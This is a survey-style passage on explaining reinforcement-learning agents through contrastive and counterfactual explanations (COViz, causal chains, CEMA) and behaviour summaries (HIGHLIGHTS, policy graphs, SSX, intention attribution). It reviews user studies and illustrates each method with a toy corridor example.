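Someone who watches agent A walk away from the door probably expected it to go right and wants to know why it didn't. This is a contrastive question, which compares what the agent did (the fact) with what the person expected instead (the foil). Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, use the philosopher Peter Lipton's wording, "Why p rather than q?" The answer can be short because it only has to cover the difference between the fact and the foil. It combines a forecast of what will follow the agent's choice with a counterfactual, a description of something that could have happened but did not.

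### One question, three foils

"Why didn't it go right?" can have at least three foils. The person may be thinking of a different action now, after which the agent returns to its policy, or of a different course of action that lasts several moves. They may also mean a different starting state, in which the agent's own policy would have led it to go right.

| Foil | Question about agent A on square 3 | What would happen | Answer |
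|---|---|---|---|
| Another action now | Why not step right? | A turns back, fetches the key and opens the door on its ninth move | The detour costs two moves |
| Another course of action | Why not go straight to the door? | A reaches the door on its third move without a key | The door is locked |
| Another starting state | When would it have gone right? | With the key in hand, A goes right and opens the door on its third move | It doesn't have the key yet |

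All three answers are true, but they leave different impressions. Someone who hears only that the detour adds two moves may think going right was nearly as good (its Q-value is 0.430, against 0.531 for going left), while someone who hears that the door is locked will think going right fails. The two answers differ because the agent's policy corrects a single wrong step immediately, whereas the longer foil keeps the agent on the wrong route.

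### A policy built from the question

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, deal with foils that last several moves. In their example, an agent has to cross a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, when it could go right as far as the wall and then up. The explainer could simply force the agent to make those moves. Van der Waa and colleagues prefer to build a foil policy that favours them but can still react to what happens on the way. They add a second set of values to the ones the agent has learned:

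Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t is the agent's own Q-value, Q_I is a bonus for the actions in the user's question, and the foil policy follows the total, Q_f. The reward behind the bonus shrinks with the distance d from the current state, in proportion to

w = exp( −(d/σ)² )

so the foil policy gradually returns to the agent's normal behaviour. The number σ (sigma) sets how far the foil extends.

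A simplified version for the corridor shows that σ, a technical setting, can change which foil the answer is about even when the user's question stays the same. Suppose the user asks why A doesn't go right as far as the door, and each step right earns a bonus of 0.2·w, with d counted in squares from square 3. On square 3 the bonus raises the value of going right to 0.630, so the agent goes right. On square 4, going left is worth 0.091 more than going right before the bonus is added. With σ = 1 the bonus there is only 0.074, so the agent turns back, as it would after a single forced step. With σ = 3 the bonus is 0.179 on square 4 and 0.128 on square 5, where it needs to exceed 0.082, so the agent continues to the locked door.

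The explainer then simulates both policies and translates the results into concepts that the user knows, such as "in the forest" or "next to a trap". This requires a trained classifier for each concept. Finally, it removes what the two futures share. After three moves in the corridor, only A's own policy has obtained the key, and only the foil policy has reached a locked door. Van der Waa and colleagues' method can report just the consequences unique to the agent's policy, or those unique to either policy. Here the shorter version would mention the key but not the locked door, which is the reason for fetching the key.

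In an online survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for the grid and chose the one they found more helpful. They tended to prefer explanations of the agent's strategy over those of a single action, and detailed explanations over brief ones. The survey did not test whether the explanations helped anyone understand the agent better. The best next move was obvious in most of the examples, so explanations of single actions may have seemed pointless.

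### Showing the road not taken

Amitai and colleagues show the alternative as a video. Their method, COViz, forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets the policy take over again, and records seven steps. The viewer sees the real agent and a red outline that moves away from it as the two futures diverge. To find informative moments, the method compares the values of the states in which the two futures end:

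importance = | V(end of the agent's future) − V(end of the alternative) |

V is the agent's own estimate of the value of a state.

In one study, three agents learned to drive on a simulated motorway. Each earned rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, but the weights differed between agents. Participants watched four scenes per agent and then judged which of two rewards the agent cared about more. One group saw COViz videos, another saw reward decomposition (bars that split a Q-value by type of reward), a third saw both, and a control group saw only the scenes. In a second study, each of 49 people used all three kinds of explanation.

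| Explanation | Correct, study 1 (115 people) | Correct, study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| Both together | 64% | 63% |

Combining COViz and reward decomposition was significantly better than using either alone in both studies, while the two did not differ significantly from each other. This makes sense because the video shows what would happen and the bars show how the agent values it. The low scores are harder to interpret, because Amitai and colleagues describe each explanation alone as better than guessing, but a guess between two rewards should be right half the time unless the questionnaire offered further options.

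Participants' opinions did not match their scores. In the second study, 57 per cent ranked COViz first and 53 per cent ranked the combination last, some because they found it confusing. In the first study, the control group gave the highest average satisfaction rating, although the differences were not significant.

COViz also shares a weakness with any foil that changes only one action, because the agent can correct that action at once. When the researchers chose scenes by the gap between Q-values, the agents usually did so, and the two videos looked almost identical. The researchers suggest forcing a sequence of actions in future. The length of the clip also matters, because a seven-move clip of the corridor would show the real agent opening the door and the alternative two squares short of it, and a viewer might conclude that stepping right leads to failure.

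### Comparing the influences along two routes

A viewer may see two routes and still not know why the agent prefers one. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) adds a comparison in words. The user proposes an action or a sequence of actions, and the system simulates it alongside the agent's own route and compares how strongly each source of reward affects the two. If the user's route runs close to a staircase, the explanation might be that going up risks a fall and going down feels safer.

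The comparison relies on influence predictors, extra networks that learn from the same experience as the agent. There is one for each source of reward c, and it learns

U_c(s, a) = | r_c | + γ·max U_c(s′, a′)

The absolute value turns a penalty into a positive strength, so a high number near a staircase means that the staircase is close. For each predictor, the system averages the values along each route and reports which route has the higher average.

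The maximum in this formula has the same side effect as in the hybrid reward architecture. The value is calculated as if the agent will next do whatever leads most directly to the source of reward, even if that source is a danger. An influence predictor therefore measures how near a danger is, not how likely the agent is to meet it. Its value supports the explanation "This route passes close to the stairs" but not "I might fall down the stairs."

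Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the explanations on 81 people, who had to predict whether an agent in a small grid would go up or down. Some of the coloured shapes in the grid were dangerous, but nobody told the participants which. After each person's first prediction, the researchers chose which shapes were dangerous so that the prediction was wrong, then kept the same shapes dangerous for two more rounds.

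| What participants saw after each round | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 85.7% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 66.7% |
| Map of the agent's values | 63.2% |
| The correct answer only | 55.0% |

Only the difference from the group without an explanation was statistically significant. With about 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real advantage over the Q-values and the map. The experiential explanations also named the dangerous shape, which was what participants needed to learn.

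The predictors are separate from the policy, so the researchers checked how well the two matched. Adding the positive influences and subtracting the negative ones gave the agent's actual choice 72 per cent of the time. This rose to 83 per cent in states where at least one influence was strong. Overall, in 28 per cent of cases, an explanation drawn from the predictors could give reasons for an action the agent did not take.

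### Other starting states

An operator may care more about what the agent will do in a new situation than about one past choice. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) show how the agent continues from states it would not normally visit. They run the agent and pause it at a random moment, then a separate exploration policy moves it to another state, and the agent continues from there. The exploration policy uses only legal moves, so the agent could reach every new starting state, which would not be guaranteed if it were placed directly in a random state.

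Frost and colleagues used a building with four rooms and an agent that had learned to reach its goal from one of them. Participants watched ten clips and then saw the agent start in a different room, where it usually failed. They had to pick its real behaviour from three videos, one of which showed a successful run. Each group had ten people. Those who had seen counterfactual trajectories were right 36.4 per cent of the time, slightly above the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. The figure was 4 per cent for those who had seen random clips from the original room and 14.6 per cent for those who had seen moments the agent treated as critical. Participants seem to have concluded from the ordinary clips that the agent was competent, and Frost and colleagues noticed that many assumed an agent that does well in one place does well everywhere.

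In a second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given state. They scored 69 per cent with counterfactual trajectories, 64 per cent with critical moments and 63 per cent with random clips, but the differences were not significant. The researchers also wrote the exploration policy by hand, which would be much harder outside a small grid.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, search for the state in which the agent would have done what the user expected. Their agent already has a world model, which is a learned model of its environment. They train a second model on the same experience in reverse order, so that it predicts the previous state. The explanation takes three steps:

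1. The user names the action they expected.
2. The forward model predicts the state that this action would have led to.
3. The reverse model works back from there to a state that could have come before it, and a decoder turns the result into a picture.

The user can then compare the picture with the real scene. If a pallet in a warehouse is one colour in the picture and another in reality, the user learns that the colour matters and can repaint the pallet without retraining the agent.

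In the user study, 70 people watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee because somebody had altered its surroundings. To identify the cause, they chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot.

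| What had changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| An essential object had moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| An essential object was missing | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

All these differences were significant, and the explanation group took no longer. They also reported more trust and less mental effort. This is the clearest benefit among the studies of counterfactuals for reinforcement learning described here, but the set-up suited the method. Singh and colleagues trained the agents in a world that never changed, so that they would fail when something moved. The reverse model learned from the same world, so its pictures showed roughly how the room used to look, and participants could find the cause of a failure by seeing what had changed.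 In a varied environment, many earlier states could precede the same action, and one picture would not show which of its details mattered. The researchers also do not report running the policy on the generated states to confirm that it would choose the expected action.

Other methods generate altered images directly. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) produces game frames in which the agent would act differently. One of its test agents plays Space Invaders without being able to see its own laser cannon. Even when the researchers requested the opposite action, the generated frames left the cannon where it was, which suggests that the cannon's position does not affect the agent.

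### How one step serves a later one

All these comparisons show that going right from square 3 turns out worse. They do not state that A fetches the key in order to open the door, as a causal link from classical planning would. Such a link has three parts: an earlier action, a condition that the action makes true, and a later action that needs the condition. In the corridor,

step onto square 1 → A has the key → step onto square 6 and open the door

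is a causal link, and opening the door earns the reward. For agent D, which is rewarded for visiting both squares, the chain runs from each visit to the reward and does not pass through an open door. So causal links can separate A from D, which saliency maps could not do.

A model-free agent has no such list, so Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, build one beside it. Their action influence model is a graph. Each node is a quantity in the environment, and each arrow carries the name of the action through which one quantity affects another. People draw the arrows, and the system then learns an equation for each from the agent's training data. In the strategy game StarCraft II, part of the graph gives this chain:

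build a supply depot → more supply depots → train marines → more friendly units → attack → more enemy units and buildings destroyed → reward

To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the system follows the arrows to the reward. A long chain would overwhelm the person asking, so the system shortens it to an explanation that names the immediate effect and the final goal but may omit the steps that connect them.

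To answer "Why not build barracks?", the system traces a chain for each action and reports where the chains differ. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot, and the model calculates that it should have three before barracks become the better choice. The answer is therefore that the agent is trying to get more supply depots, with the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

The researchers tested these explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. After watching clips of the game and asking why or why-not questions, participants predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They earned two points for a right answer and one for "I don't know".

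| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables relevant to the action | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8, so people without an explanation had learned very little. The causal chains were significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and the relevant variables (p = 0.034), but the more detailed version was not. None of the explanations significantly affected trust.

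A follow-up by the same group, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), points out that the method's equations may not show why the agent chose an action. They describe the environment, so they show why the action would be a good idea. To better reflect the agent's own reasons, the follow-up bases its explanations on a small decision tree that imitates the policy. The tree predicted the agent's actions between 68 and 97 per cent of the time, depending on the task.

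The researchers also changed the content of the explanations after asking 30 people to explain an agent's behaviour in their own words. In the 240 explanations, people often mentioned a later action that the current one made possible, such as building barracks so that the agent could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which "A enables B and B causes C". For example, a storm leaves water on a road, which makes ice possible, and the ice causes an accident. The follow-up adds the later step, the distal action, to each explanation. An agent might train marines because it has too few units, so that it can attack later, with the aim of destroying the enemy's base. A recurrent network predicts the distal action from the sequence of recent states and actions.

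In one study, 90 people each worked through three tasks and saw each type of explanation once, in different combinations. They made four predictions per task.

| Task | No explanation | Causal chain | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an opponent | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The paper gives two slightly different figures for causal chains in the first task. Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three tasks, but significantly better than ordinary causal chains only in the joint building task. The question in that task was also different, because participants had to choose their own next action to support the agent. Knowing the agent's later step would plausibly help with that choice, but the researchers leave open what caused the difference in results.

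Both methods depend on people drawing the graph correctly. If nobody includes "has the key" as a node, no chain can pass through it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the graph from the agent's experience instead. It recovered a similar chain in StarCraft II, from supply depots through barracks to marines, but found no link between the number of workers and the amount of money, because the agent had rarely tried building more workers. A learned graph can therefore reveal gaps in the agent's experience, but it will misinform anyone who takes it as a description of the game.

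### Causes among other drivers

A fixed graph is harder to draw when the agent shares a road with other drivers, since who affects whom changes from second to second. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, replace the graph with simulation. In their main example, a car cuts in front of an autonomous vehicle and slows down, and the autonomous vehicle changes lanes. A passenger asks why. Their system, CEMA, works as follows:

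1. It rewinds the scene to a point before the lane change.
2. It simulates many possible continuations. In some the vehicle changes lanes, and in others it doesn't.
3. It looks for features of the continuations that go together with the lane change.

The third step produces two kinds of answer. To find the purpose of the lane change, CEMA compares the average of each part of the reward with and without it. Suppose the vehicle reaches its destination in 40 seconds on average when it changes lanes and in 52 when it doesn't. If no other part of the reward differs as much, the answer is that it changed lanes to arrive sooner. To find what in the traffic prompted the lane change, CEMA trains a simple classifier to predict it from the other vehicles' movements, and ranks those movements by their weight in the classifier. Here the answer would be that the car in front is slower and braking.

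The method follows a psychological theory by Quillien and Lucas, in which people judge causes by imagining alternatives close to what happened and noticing which factors vary with the outcome. The result therefore depends on which alternatives the simulator produces. If the car in front brakes in every simulation, its braking cannot vary with the lane change, and the classifier will give it no weight. The method also cannot separate two features that always occur together.

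In tests, the causes CEMA identified agreed with experts' explanations, even in heavy traffic. Gyevnar and colleagues also collected explanations written by people and asked participants to rate these and CEMA's. On average, participants rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the human ones, and CEMA's explanations increased trust in autonomous vehicles. Neither result shows that the explanations helped passengers predict what the vehicle would do.

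### Choosing among counterfactuals

Every method in this section has to choose from many counterfactuals. COViz assumes that the second-best action is the most relevant foil. Alabdulkarim and colleagues let the user propose one, which is better when the user has a particular alternative in mind but little help when the user is puzzled and has none to propose.

Some counterfactuals describe situations that cannot occur. Agent A can never stand on square 1 without the key, because it picks the key up by stepping there. Others are possible but lie outside the agent's training, and these can be more misleading. If somebody unlocks the door, A still goes left to fetch the key, because it has only been trained with a locked door and its rule is to go left without the key. A person who understands A's purpose would expect it to go straight to the door, so "it would have gone right if the door had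 been unlocked" sounds like a good explanation, but it is false. An observer who saw A fetch the key after the door was unlocked might conclude instead that A wants the key for its own sake.

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* argues that definitions from supervised learning, where a model decides on each input separately, do not carry over directly. In supervised learning, a counterfactual is an input as similar as possible to the original that produces the desired output. If a bank refuses a loan, the counterfactual may show the applicant what to change on the form. In the corridor, a similar situation can be many moves away. Square 3 with the key differs from A's situation in a single feature but is four moves away. Square 2 without the key is only one move away, but A goes left there too.

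Researchers have therefore proposed further criteria. Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, look for plausible states close to the original. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws on an earlier definition in which an alternative sequence may differ from the original in at most k actions and must lead to a better outcome. *ACTER* (2024) searches for sequences of actions that a user could carry out, and uses simulations to estimate how far their success depends on chance. It also offers a varied set of sequences, since one may not suit every user. The table lists the main criteria, each with a corridor example that fails it.

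| Criterion | What it means | A counterfactual that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The agent really would act differently | The door is unlocked |
| Close | It changes no more than necessary | A has the key and also starts on square 5 |
| Reachable | The situation can occur | A is on square 1 without the key |
| Actionable | The user can bring it about | A had a different reward during training |
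| Reliable | The result does not depend on luck | None, because nothing in the corridor is random |
| Diverse | Several examples show different possibilities | Three states that all give A the key and differ only in its position |

These criteria can conflict, because a varied set has to include some examples that are further from the original. Meeting them also does not guarantee a useful explanation. In the user study for *ACTER*, people preferred the counterfactuals but were no better at diagnosing or correcting failures than people who saw simpler explanations that they couldn't act on. *ACTER* compares this result with findings from supervised learning that counterfactuals can give people false confidence in their predictions.

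Contrastive explanations of a policy also require the reader to remember the other policy and combine it with the listed differences. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared complete explanations of a policy with explanations that gave only its differences from a policy the user already knew. Complete explanations generally worked better when they were the same size as the contrastive ones or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. This counts against the assumption that shorter contrastive answers are easier to understand, although the study concerned whole policies and not single choices.

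The evidence also comes from simple tasks. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that methods for generating counterfactual states have so far been limited to environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. In a grid world, a researcher can list the states and check which ones the agent can reach. If the agent works from camera images, a generated image may look realistic but show a situation the agent could never encounter.

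## Condensing long behaviour into key moments, subgoals and strategies

A contrastive explanation starts with a question about a particular choice, but someone deciding whether to trust an agent may first want to know how it generally behaves. Watching everything it does takes too long. For example, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, recorded 10,000 steps of Ms. Pac-Man for each agent they studied. A summary can select a few moments from such a recording, group similar states, or replace a run of actions with the name of a strategy, such as "fetch the key".

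### Moments when a mistake would be costly

A strategy summary is a small selection of states or clips meant to convey how an agent behaves in general. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the states in which the choice of action matters most. They measure the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If all the actions are worth about the same, the agent's choice hardly matters, and the importance is close to zero. Saulières traces this measure to work by Clouse in 1996. Other researchers had used it to decide when a teacher should advise a learning agent.

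The algorithm builds the summary while the agent plays. With the settings from the original experiments, it works as follows:

1. After each step, the program stores the state and action in a list that holds the latest 40.
2. It calculates the importance of the current state from the agent's own Q-values.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the program selects the state. If the summary is full, the program selects the state only if it is more important than the least important one there, which then drops out.
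4. Ten steps later, the program saves the list as a clip. The viewer therefore sees what led up to the selected state and what followed.
5. For 50 steps after selecting a state, the program selects no others, so that clips don't overlap. It stops after 50 simulated games.

Because of the fifth rule, the program can miss a very important state that comes soon after a less important one. Huber and colleagues avoid this by recording the games first and then going through the states in order of importance.

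The five most important states may also look alike, such as five scenes of Pac-Man cornered by a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces the old state if the new one is more important. A less important state can then stay in the summary as long as no similar state is more important. The method needs a way to measure how similar two states are.

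Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time and asked people which of two agents played better. In two experiments, with 40 and 48 people, participants answered correctly more often with clips chosen by either version of HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips. The diversity variant helped most with the two agents that were closest in ability. HIGHLIGHTS is still a common baseline, for example in the user study of written summaries in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

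The measure needs sensible Q-values even for actions the agent would never choose. Huber and colleagues found that it did not work well in the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man. The game has nine actions, some of which often do the same thing, and two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions. An agent learns little about actions it rarely tries, so their Q-values can be arbitrarily low. They therefore used the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions instead. But if "left" and "up-left" both take Ms. Pac-Man away from a ghost, this gap is close to zero even when every other move is fatal.

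Most summaries also describe only one agent. *I Don't Think So* (2021) instead compares two agents by looking for states where they disagree. For agents A and B in the corridor, this would be square 1 with the key, where their routes diverge.

### The most important step in the corridor

The table shows state importance at each of agent A's seven moves, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| A's position | Q-value of A's move | Q-value of the other move | Importance |
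|---|---|---|---|
| Square 3, no key | 0.531 | 0.430 | 0.101 |
| Square 2, no key | 0.590 | 0.478 | 0.112 |
| Square 1, with key | 0.656 | 0 | 0.656 |
| Square 2, with key | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.139 |
| Square 3, with key | 0.810 | 0.656 | 0.154 |
| Square 4, with key | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.171 |
| Square 5, with key | 1 | 0.810 | 0.190 |

A step in the wrong direction usually adds two moves, which multiplies the value by 0.9² = 0.81. The importance is therefore 19 per cent of the value of the correct move, so it rises as the agent gets closer to the reward. Square 1 is the exception, because a step left from there takes the agent through the exit and ends the episode without a reward.

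A summary limited to one moment would therefore show square 1. If the clip included one state on either side, the viewer would see A step onto the key and turn round. Square 1 is important because of the exit beside it, not because of the key, although the clip makes it look like a good choice. If square 0 were an ordinary square, the importance of square 1 would fall to 0.125 and the summary would show the last step to the door instead.

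In both cases, the summary leaves out the first step left, the one that puzzled the observer. It has the lowest importance of the seven because A could correct a mistake there with little loss of reward. The clip from square 1 also leaves out the door, so a viewer could easily mistake A for agent C, which is rewarded just for picking up the key. Agent D, which is rewarded for visiting both squares, would produce the same clip. A high score means that a wrong action would lose a lot of reward, not that the agent is trying to reach that state.

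The scores also depend on the agent's own estimates. If A had wrongly learned that it could come back from the exit, it would estimate the value of going left from square 1 at 0.531, and the importance would again be 0.125. The summary would therefore leave out the state in which the agent's error is most dangerous.

### Scoring actions by their effect on a condition

A history explanation lets the user say which outcome matters. Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2023), in *Predicate-based explanation of Reinforcement Learning*, start with a recorded sequence of states and actions and a condition that is true at the end, such as "the door is open". For each action in the sequence, they simulate futures that start with that action and then follow the policy. The utility u(s, a) is the probability that the condition is true after k steps. The score is

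score(s, a) = u(s, a) − average of u(s, a′) over the other actions a′

It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative score means that the action made the condition less likely than the alternatives would have.

If each future in the corridor lasts seven moves, including the one being scored, A's first three moves each score 1, because after a wrong step A would either run out of time or leave by the exit. The last four moves score 0, because A could still take a wrong step and open the door in time. The history explanation therefore picks out fetching the key, including the first step left, which state importance ranked last. But the result depends on k. With nine moves, A would also have time to recover from a wrong step at either of its first two moves, and only the turn on square 1 would score 1. By default, Saulières and colleagues set k to the length of the recorded sequence.

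In a random environment, the program has to follow every possible future. If an opponent has seven possible replies at each turn, as in the game Connect 4, there are 16,807 possible sequences of replies over five turns and more than 282 million over ten. Saulières and colleagues prove that this difficulty is inherent in the problem. Calculating an exact score is #W[1]-hard in k, meaning that it is at least as hard as counting the groups of k people in a social network who all know one another. With known methods, the time needed to count such groups grows as a power of the network's size, and this power rises with k.

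The connection becomes clear if we turn the counting problem into a scoring problem:

1. Take a network of n people. When the agent chooses the action "start", the environment adds one randomly chosen person to a list at each of k steps.
2. Let the condition be that the k people on the list are all different and all know one another. This is easy to check.
3. There are n^k equally likely lists, and each suitable group appears in k! of them, once for every possible order. The probability of meeting the condition is therefore k! × (number of groups) / n^k.
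4. Give the agent one alternative to "start", which leads to a dead end where the condition is never true. The score of "start" is then exactly this probability.
5. Anyone who could calculate the score quickly could multiply it by n^k / k! and so count the groups quickly.

Saulières and colleagues therefore use an approximation. The program follows every possible outcome for the first part of each future, but only the most likely outcome for the last n steps. In tests on sequences of five actions, approximating the last four steps cut the average time for Connect 4 from 21.5 to 0.3 seconds. The approximate scores had an average similarity of 0.918 to the exact ones, where 1 means identical.

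This figure is less reassuring than it looks because it measures disagreement relative to the worst possible case, while the user sees only the top action or actions. On average over the settings tested, the approximation picked the same top action as the exact method in 76 per cent of the Connect 4 sequences, so in about a quarter of them the user would be told that a different action mattered most. In two other tasks, the top actions matched in 87 to 88 per cent of sequences. The method also requires knowing the probabilities of all outcomes in advance.

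*Backward Explanations via Redefinition of Predicates* (2024), by the same researchers, explains longer sequences by working backwards. In its example, Bob works, shops, watches TV, naps, eats, waters the plants and reads. To explain why he is not hungry at the end, the program examines the last four actions and finds that eating mattered most. It then works out which features of Bob's state just before he ate made eating effective. This gives a new condition, "Bob is hungry and the fridge is full", and the program searches the earlier actions for the one that contributed most to it, which is shopping.

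Each search covers only a few steps, so the program can calculate exact scores. Finding the new conditions is also difficult because their number can grow exponentially with the number of features, so the program finds only one. The explanation "he shopped, so he could eat" is sensible and resembles a causal link. But Saulières and colleagues suggest treating each new condition as a subgoal, and it would be odd to say that Bob was trying to be hungry. The condition describes a situation in which eating helped, not necessarily one he was aiming for.

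### Maps of situations

A policy graph summarises an agent's behaviour. Each node is a group of states, and each arrow shows an action, the node it leads to and how often this happens. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) builds one by describing every state with a few true-or-false statements, treating states with the same description as a single node, and counting the agent's moves between nodes. The method needs only recordings of the agent, not its network or its reward.

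With the statements "A has the key" and "the door is open", the graph of agent A has three nodes:

no key → (left) → key → (right) → door open

This is more informative than A's one-line rule because it includes the door, but the door appears only because somebody chose a statement about it. The graph is also imprecise about timing. In each run, A reaches the key on the second of two moves left, so the graph gives each move left a 50 per cent chance of reaching it. According to the graph, A could go left ten times and still not have the key, which is impossible in the corridor.

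One way to test a graph is to play the game with it, choosing each action with the probability the graph gives. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues did this in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup together. In one kitchen, an agent and its partner scored 108 points on average. When the simplest graph replaced the agent, the pair scored nothing. An analyst could easily have thought that graph complete, because it included the contents of the pots and directions to every object. A graph that also recorded the partner's position matched the original score.

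### Doors, keys and other places to aim for

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, derive the groups from the way the agent moves. They argue that the important states in a HIGHLIGHTS summary are not necessarily states to aim for, and their method, SSX (Strategic State eXplanation), looks for intermediate goals instead:

1. It finds the most likely path between every pair of states when the agent follows its policy.
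2. It groups states that are connected by likely paths.
3. For each state s in a group Φ, it counts C(s, Φ), the number of these paths that start in the group, end outside it and pass through s.
4. It selects states with high counts that are far apart from one another. These are the strategic states.

Luss and colleagues first applied the method to a grid with four rooms. The groups matched the rooms almost perfectly, and the strategic states were the doors. In larger tasks, there are too many states to compare every pair, so the method considers only states within a few steps of the current one.

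In one of these tasks, an agent had to get through a door to reach its goal. When the door was locked, the strategic states showed the agent facing the key and then getting it, while those for another agent trained with an unlocked door showed it facing the door and then going through. The locked-door explanation looks much like the one agent A's observer needs, since it presents the key as a step towards the goal.

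The researchers also trained two agents for a small version of Pac-Man, one rewarded for eating food and the other for hunting the ghost. They asked people to tell which agent an explanation described, and had answers from 32 people after removing likely duplicates. People did significantly better with SSX than with a display of decision-tree rules. They called fewer than 5 per cent of the SSX explanations unclear, compared with more than 25 per cent of the rules. The study did not compare SSX with HIGHLIGHTS.

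However, the count C only measures how many paths pass through a state, so it doesn't show why the agent goes there. Suppose SSX groups the states where the agent is on squares 2 to 5 and doesn't have the key. More paths out of this group pass through square 2 than through any other square, so the strategic state is square 2, which is next to the key. This is true for both agent A and agent B, even though B only passes the key on its way to the exit. A viewer who knows about keys and doors would probably conclude that both agents were trying to fetch the key.

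Saulières describes a related summary, a partly ordered list of landmarks, which are milestones the agent seeks to reach. Even a milestone the agent cannot avoid may not be a goal. B, for example, must pick up the key to reach the exit, whether or not the key is one of its goals.

People's expectations can also affect the explanations through the method's settings. Luss and colleagues chose the number of groups so that the result would make sense to people. This probably makes the explanations easier to follow, but also more likely to show the subgoals a person would have had.

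### Attributing intentions to a graph

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues make the subgoals explicit and then check them against the recordings. The analyst proposes a "desire", which consists of a set of states and an action to take there. The desire to serve soup, for example, means handing over the soup when the agent is holding it at the serving counter. For each state, the program calculates the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire:

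I_d(s) = Σ P(path) · P(a_d | last state of the path)

The sum covers all paths through the graph from s to a state where the agent can fulfil desire d, and a_d is the action that fulfils it. If the agent has an 80 per cent chance of bringing soup to the counter and then a 90 per cent chance of handing it over, the value is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The program attributes an intention to the agent only if this value reaches a commitment threshold, C. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent in the example intends to serve soup, but with a threshold of 0.8 it does not. Two measures show the effect of the threshold:

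- **Coverage:** the share of time the agent spends in states where it has an attributed intention. The paper calls this interpretability.
- **Reliability:** the probability that the agent fulfils an intention once the program has attributed it.

A higher threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. With a threshold of 0.5, one agent was attributed an intention 77 per cent of the time and fulfilled it with a probability of 91 per cent. In a different kitchen, the explanations for agents that specialised in serving soup were also highly reliable but covered only about 15 per cent of the behaviour.

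Reliability means little if it covers only a small share of the agent's behaviour. An agent that moved at random also appeared to fulfil its intentions reliably, but only in the rare situations where random moves happened to work. In one kitchen, these situations made up less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

Both measures also come from the graph itself, so they can miss its faults. The four graphs had nearly the same reliability and coverage in the kitchen where the simplest graph scored zero, so it is also worth testing a graph by using it to play the game.

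Gaps in coverage can be useful. In one run, an agent had no attributed intention between steps 200 and 280. The researchers looked at this period and found that the agent was stuck because its partner had not passed it a plate.

This use of "intention" is weaker than the earlier definition of intended outcomes. A graph with the desire "pick up the key" would attribute that intention to agent B with complete reliability, even though B picks up the key only as a side effect.

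### From actions to strategies

A summary can also group actions rather than states. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, did this for a team of four tanks in StarCraft II that had to defeat an enemy and reach a target by way of eight strategic points. The researchers stored the team's actions in a memory network that merges similar events, combined actions over intervals of time and removed repeats. This reduced one winning episode of 254 steps to a list of 26 entries, such as "north" for steps 37 to 48 and "attack enemy 2" for steps 61 to 68.

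The list is much easier to read than the full record, but it gives only compass directions and targets. It omits the eight strategic points that a separate network was using to direct the tanks, so a reader can see that the team went north but not which point it was heading for.

In an online survey, people compared videos with and without explanations and rated clarity, usefulness and satisfaction. Overall agreement was 83 per cent for this task and 87 per cent for a simpler one. Wai and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped people predict what the tanks would do. Ratings and performance can differ. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants answered questions about teamwork better with the paper's summaries than with a flowchart-style baseline, but showed only a limited preference for the summaries.

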